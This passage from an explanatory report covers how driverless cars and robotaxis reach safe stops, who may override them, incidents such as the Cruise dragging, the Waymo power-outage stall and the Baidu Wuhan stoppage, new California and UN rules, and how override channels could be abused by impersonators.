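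Much of the supervision in that demonstration came from Guam, thousands of miles away, which supports giving people on the ground a supervisory role.

Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours for the J208. Even if none of those hours included a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such failures would be about one per 270 hours. The number of times a monitoring pilot had to step in would be more informative, because the flights where that happened might have ended differently without a pilot.

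## Override in driverless cars

A pilotless air taxi that loses contact with its operator has to keep flying until it can land, but a driverless car can usually stop and wait for help. Designers of driverless cars therefore aim for a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that the car tries to reach when it cannot continue. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for test cars, defines the purpose of this condition as reducing the risk of a crash.

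### Who has to bring the car to a stop

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives or constantly supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but someone in the driver's seat must take over when the car requests it. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a Level 3 car may be able to pull onto an empty shoulder, but cannot guarantee a safe stop where there is no shoulder. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself everywhere it is designed to operate. A Level 5 car could do so on any road that a person could drive.

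Level 3 has the same weakness as an autopilot that disconnects and hands a confusing problem to its crew. Level 4 avoids this, and stopping a car is much simpler than landing an aircraft. From 50 kilometres per hour, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in less than three seconds and about 20 metres. After a fault, its brakes, steering and computers have to keep working for only those few seconds, or perhaps a minute if it has to find a place to pull over. An airliner over an ocean might need its flight controls and computers to keep working for hours.

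California also requires manufacturers to describe how the car will come to a controlled stop if the fallback itself fails and the driving system can no longer reach a minimal risk condition.

### Where to stop

The best place to stop depends on what has failed. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a low-speed shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. Any further movement is a risk because the shuttle can't detect what is ahead of it.

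Stanford's Center for Internet and Society proposed ranking stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department (Stanford CIS, 2022). Such a ranking helps only if the car can identify what is wrong. ISO's international standard (2024) covers how a car should carry out the stop but not how it should detect a failure and decide to stop, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases.

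A driverless car that stops in a bad place can endanger other people. A driver approaching a stationary car at 80 kilometres per hour needs about 75 metres to stop, if he takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. On a bend or behind a lorry, he may not see the stopped car until he is too close to stop. A car can also block an ambulance or stop on a railway crossing, where it would be safer to keep moving even with a fault.

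### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision. The taxi slowed only slightly before hitting her.

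The taxi then stopped. But its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, as Fortune (2024) reports. It dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her.

Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback after a minor side impact because it clears the lane. Here, as on Qantas 72, the computer acted on a misjudgment of the situation, and pulling over made the injuries worse. A remote observer could not have been expected to prevent this, since a car at walking pace covers 20 feet in about four seconds.

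A safer rule would keep the car still after any collision that might involve a person, until someone has checked its cameras. If one such collision in 1,000 leaves a person under the car and each check takes two minutes, the rule would block lanes for about 33 hours in total for each dragging it prevented. That delay is worth accepting on city streets, but a car waiting on a motorway could cause another crash.

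Exponent's analysis was part of a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. This gives more reason to doubt the report's conclusions about the companies' conduct than to doubt its technical account of the crash.

According to Cruise, the review found that the evidence did not establish that staff intended to mislead regulators the next day. Staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. A regulator deciding whether to take a fleet off the road often depends on the company to explain what its cars did.

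### Who may intervene in a robotaxi

Under California's definition, a passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but has no role in operating it. Robotaxi services such as Waymo also have a button that requests a stop. The car chooses where to stop, so it can avoid stopping in a junction or a fast lane. This is reasonable because a passenger may not see the traffic behind. Once the car has stopped, the passenger can usually get out, whereas an air taxi passenger has to wait until the aircraft lands.

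The California DMV distinguishes two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, for example by confirming that a lane is open, and leaves the driving to the car. The car can therefore reject advice that its sensors contradict, such as an instruction to proceed while a cyclist is crossing. Because the link has a delay, the car may also have better information than the assistant about the next second or two.

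The car may reject a remote assistant's instruction to drive, but it must carry out an instruction to come to a controlled stop in its current path and stay there. This assumes that a mistaken stop is safer than mistakenly driving on, which is usually true on a quiet street but often false on an elevated motorway.

A company can send one order to its whole fleet of driverless cars, such as to pull over or avoid a district. It knows about storms, fires and software faults that a single car cannot detect. How each car complies must still depend on its own sensors, because only they can detect a cyclist beside it. A car should be able to delay pulling over until the kerb is clear, but not to ignore the order and continue its trip.

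Police and fire crews mostly give orders through the remote staff, who can stop the car, move it as directed or allow an officer to move it. During a traffic stop, a remote assistant must obey the officer and may not move the car until told to. The staff should still refuse orders from a stranger who merely claims to be an officer. The car should still brake for pedestrians while it follows an officer's directions, since the officer may not see everyone around it.

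### When the helpers run out

Like Wisk, robotaxi companies rely on few of their vehicles needing help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers and left traffic lights dark at major junctions. Waymo's cars froze in the middle of trips across the city, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

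Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage led to so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

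A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute.

| Requests per minute | Requests waiting after half an hour | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Few or none | Usually seconds |
| 50 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 100 | 1,800 | 45 minutes |

Stationary cars also create new requests by blocking other cars. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the outage, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each request separately can fail to account for this order.

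Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It also announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to IoT Insider, but they left cars stranded when thousands of crossings required them.

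With fewer checks, the cars would depend less on their human helpers, but the helpers would have fewer chances to catch mistakes. Under the rule for keeping an override, the checks are worthwhile at a dark junction only if the errors they prevent would do more harm than the delays they cause. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could handle most dark signals, but they don't show how many of those crossings would have gone well without a person's confirmation.

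California now requires companies to explain how they set their remote staffing levels. Staff may answer only the types of request they are trained to handle, so a company can't use untrained employees to cover a surge in requests.

### A fleet that stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxis began stopping on major roads in Wuhan. Police received the first calls at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, 2026). More than 100 cars stopped, and police gave "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, 2026).

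Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Some people were inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose screen showed that help would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes, he pressed the SOS button and reached customer service in under 20 seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, said staff were on their way and offered a refund, but the call did not get the car moving. If 100 cars stop at once and ten crews each need 20 minutes to recover a car, the last car will block the road for more than three hours.

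A later article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping in place. It also reports several rear-end collisions. Baidu had not published the cause or its remedies when FintecDaily wrote in September, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

If it is correct, the cars may have had working sensors and brakes when they stopped in fast traffic. A car with working sensors could continue on its own, at least to the next exit or a wide shoulder, like an aircraft following its lost-link procedure. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the driving system to find a reasonable course of action using its own equipment if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

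Baidu suspended the service the next day. Users reported in August that they could hail cars again in some outlying districts, where traffic is lighter.

### California's rules for emergencies

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies these provisions to commercial Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles under 10,001 pounds. Companies must staff an emergency telephone line whenever a car is on a public road and answer calls within 30 seconds. An official standing near the car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a voice device. The staff must know the car's situation and be able to stop it or have it moved.

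Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid the area. This deadline is for sending the order, so a car caught behind a fire engine may take longer to get out.

California's rule only requires that if a driverless car has a manual override system, the system must let police and firefighters stop or move the car. The California DMV's summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makes the rule sound stronger than it is by listing access to manual override systems among the requirements.

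An override in the car matters most when the network has failed, because remote staff who have lost contact with the car cannot move it. Without the override, a fire crew would have to tow the car or push it aside. The company must give emergency services a plan that covers how to tow the car, disconnect its power and free its passengers, including where to cut the bodywork.

Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The regulator can limit a fleet's size or where and when it operates, and can suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. These powers can keep a dangerous fleet off the road the next day, but they are too slow to clear a junction for a waiting ambulance.

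### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international one. Manufacturers must build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The car has to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026), and manufacturers must support this with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads.

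The regulation is not yet in force. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and countries have six months from the notification to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month.

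The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States and China. Neither country belongs to the agreement behind the first regulation, so the first regulation will not directly govern robotaxis in San Francisco or Wuhan. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel regulation requires a safety case, several kinds of testing, and monitoring after the cars enter service. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA calls the two regulations a beginning and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

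### Every override is also a way in

An attacker who can impersonate someone authorized to stop a robotaxi can also stop it. The damage depends on how many cars a single command can stop.

| Way in | What an attacker needs | Cars that one false order could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Override inside the car | Access to the car, and any key or code | One |
| Voice device on the car | A convincing claim to be an officer | One |
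| Remote assistant's console | An employee's login | Those the console can reach |
| Order to avoid an area | An official's login, or a good imitation | Every car in or near the area |
| Order to the whole fleet | Control of the company's central system | All of them |

In a fleet of 1,000 cars, one successful attack on the central system every 100 years would stop as many cars on average as ten attacks a year on single cars. But the central attack would do more harm, because the company could not recover 1,000 cars at once. The Wuhan stoppage, which involved only about a tenth as many cars, gives some idea of the result.

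California requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against intrusions and "false vehicle control commands". Authentication alone does not stop a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login. Orders to avoid an area are particularly hard to secure because officials may send them by any commonly available method and identify the place by a street address. This makes it easy for officials to send orders in an emergency, but also for someone else to fake them if the company does not check the sender.

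Requiring a second employee to approve every order would reduce the risk, but it would use up part of the two minutes. A company could instead require a second approval only for orders that affect more than a set number of cars. An order to clear the streets around a burning building might affect ten cars and could go out immediately, while an order to stop 1,000 would need approval. An attacker could still send many small orders, so the limit would have to apply to the total number of cars affected over several minutes.

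Driverless cars can limit the damage from an attack on their central system by continuing to avoid collisions whatever commands the system sends. An attacker who took over the system could then block roads but would find it harder to make cars hit people. A car that follows every command to stop is still vulnerable to a false one, especially in fast traffic. If its own sensors and brakes were working, it could drive to a shoulder instead of stopping in a live lane, but this would also delay a genuine emergency stop.

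An override inside each car affects the fewest cars at a time. A police officer could use it to move a car when the network was down or under an attacker's control, and a thief who learned how it worked could take only the car he was in.
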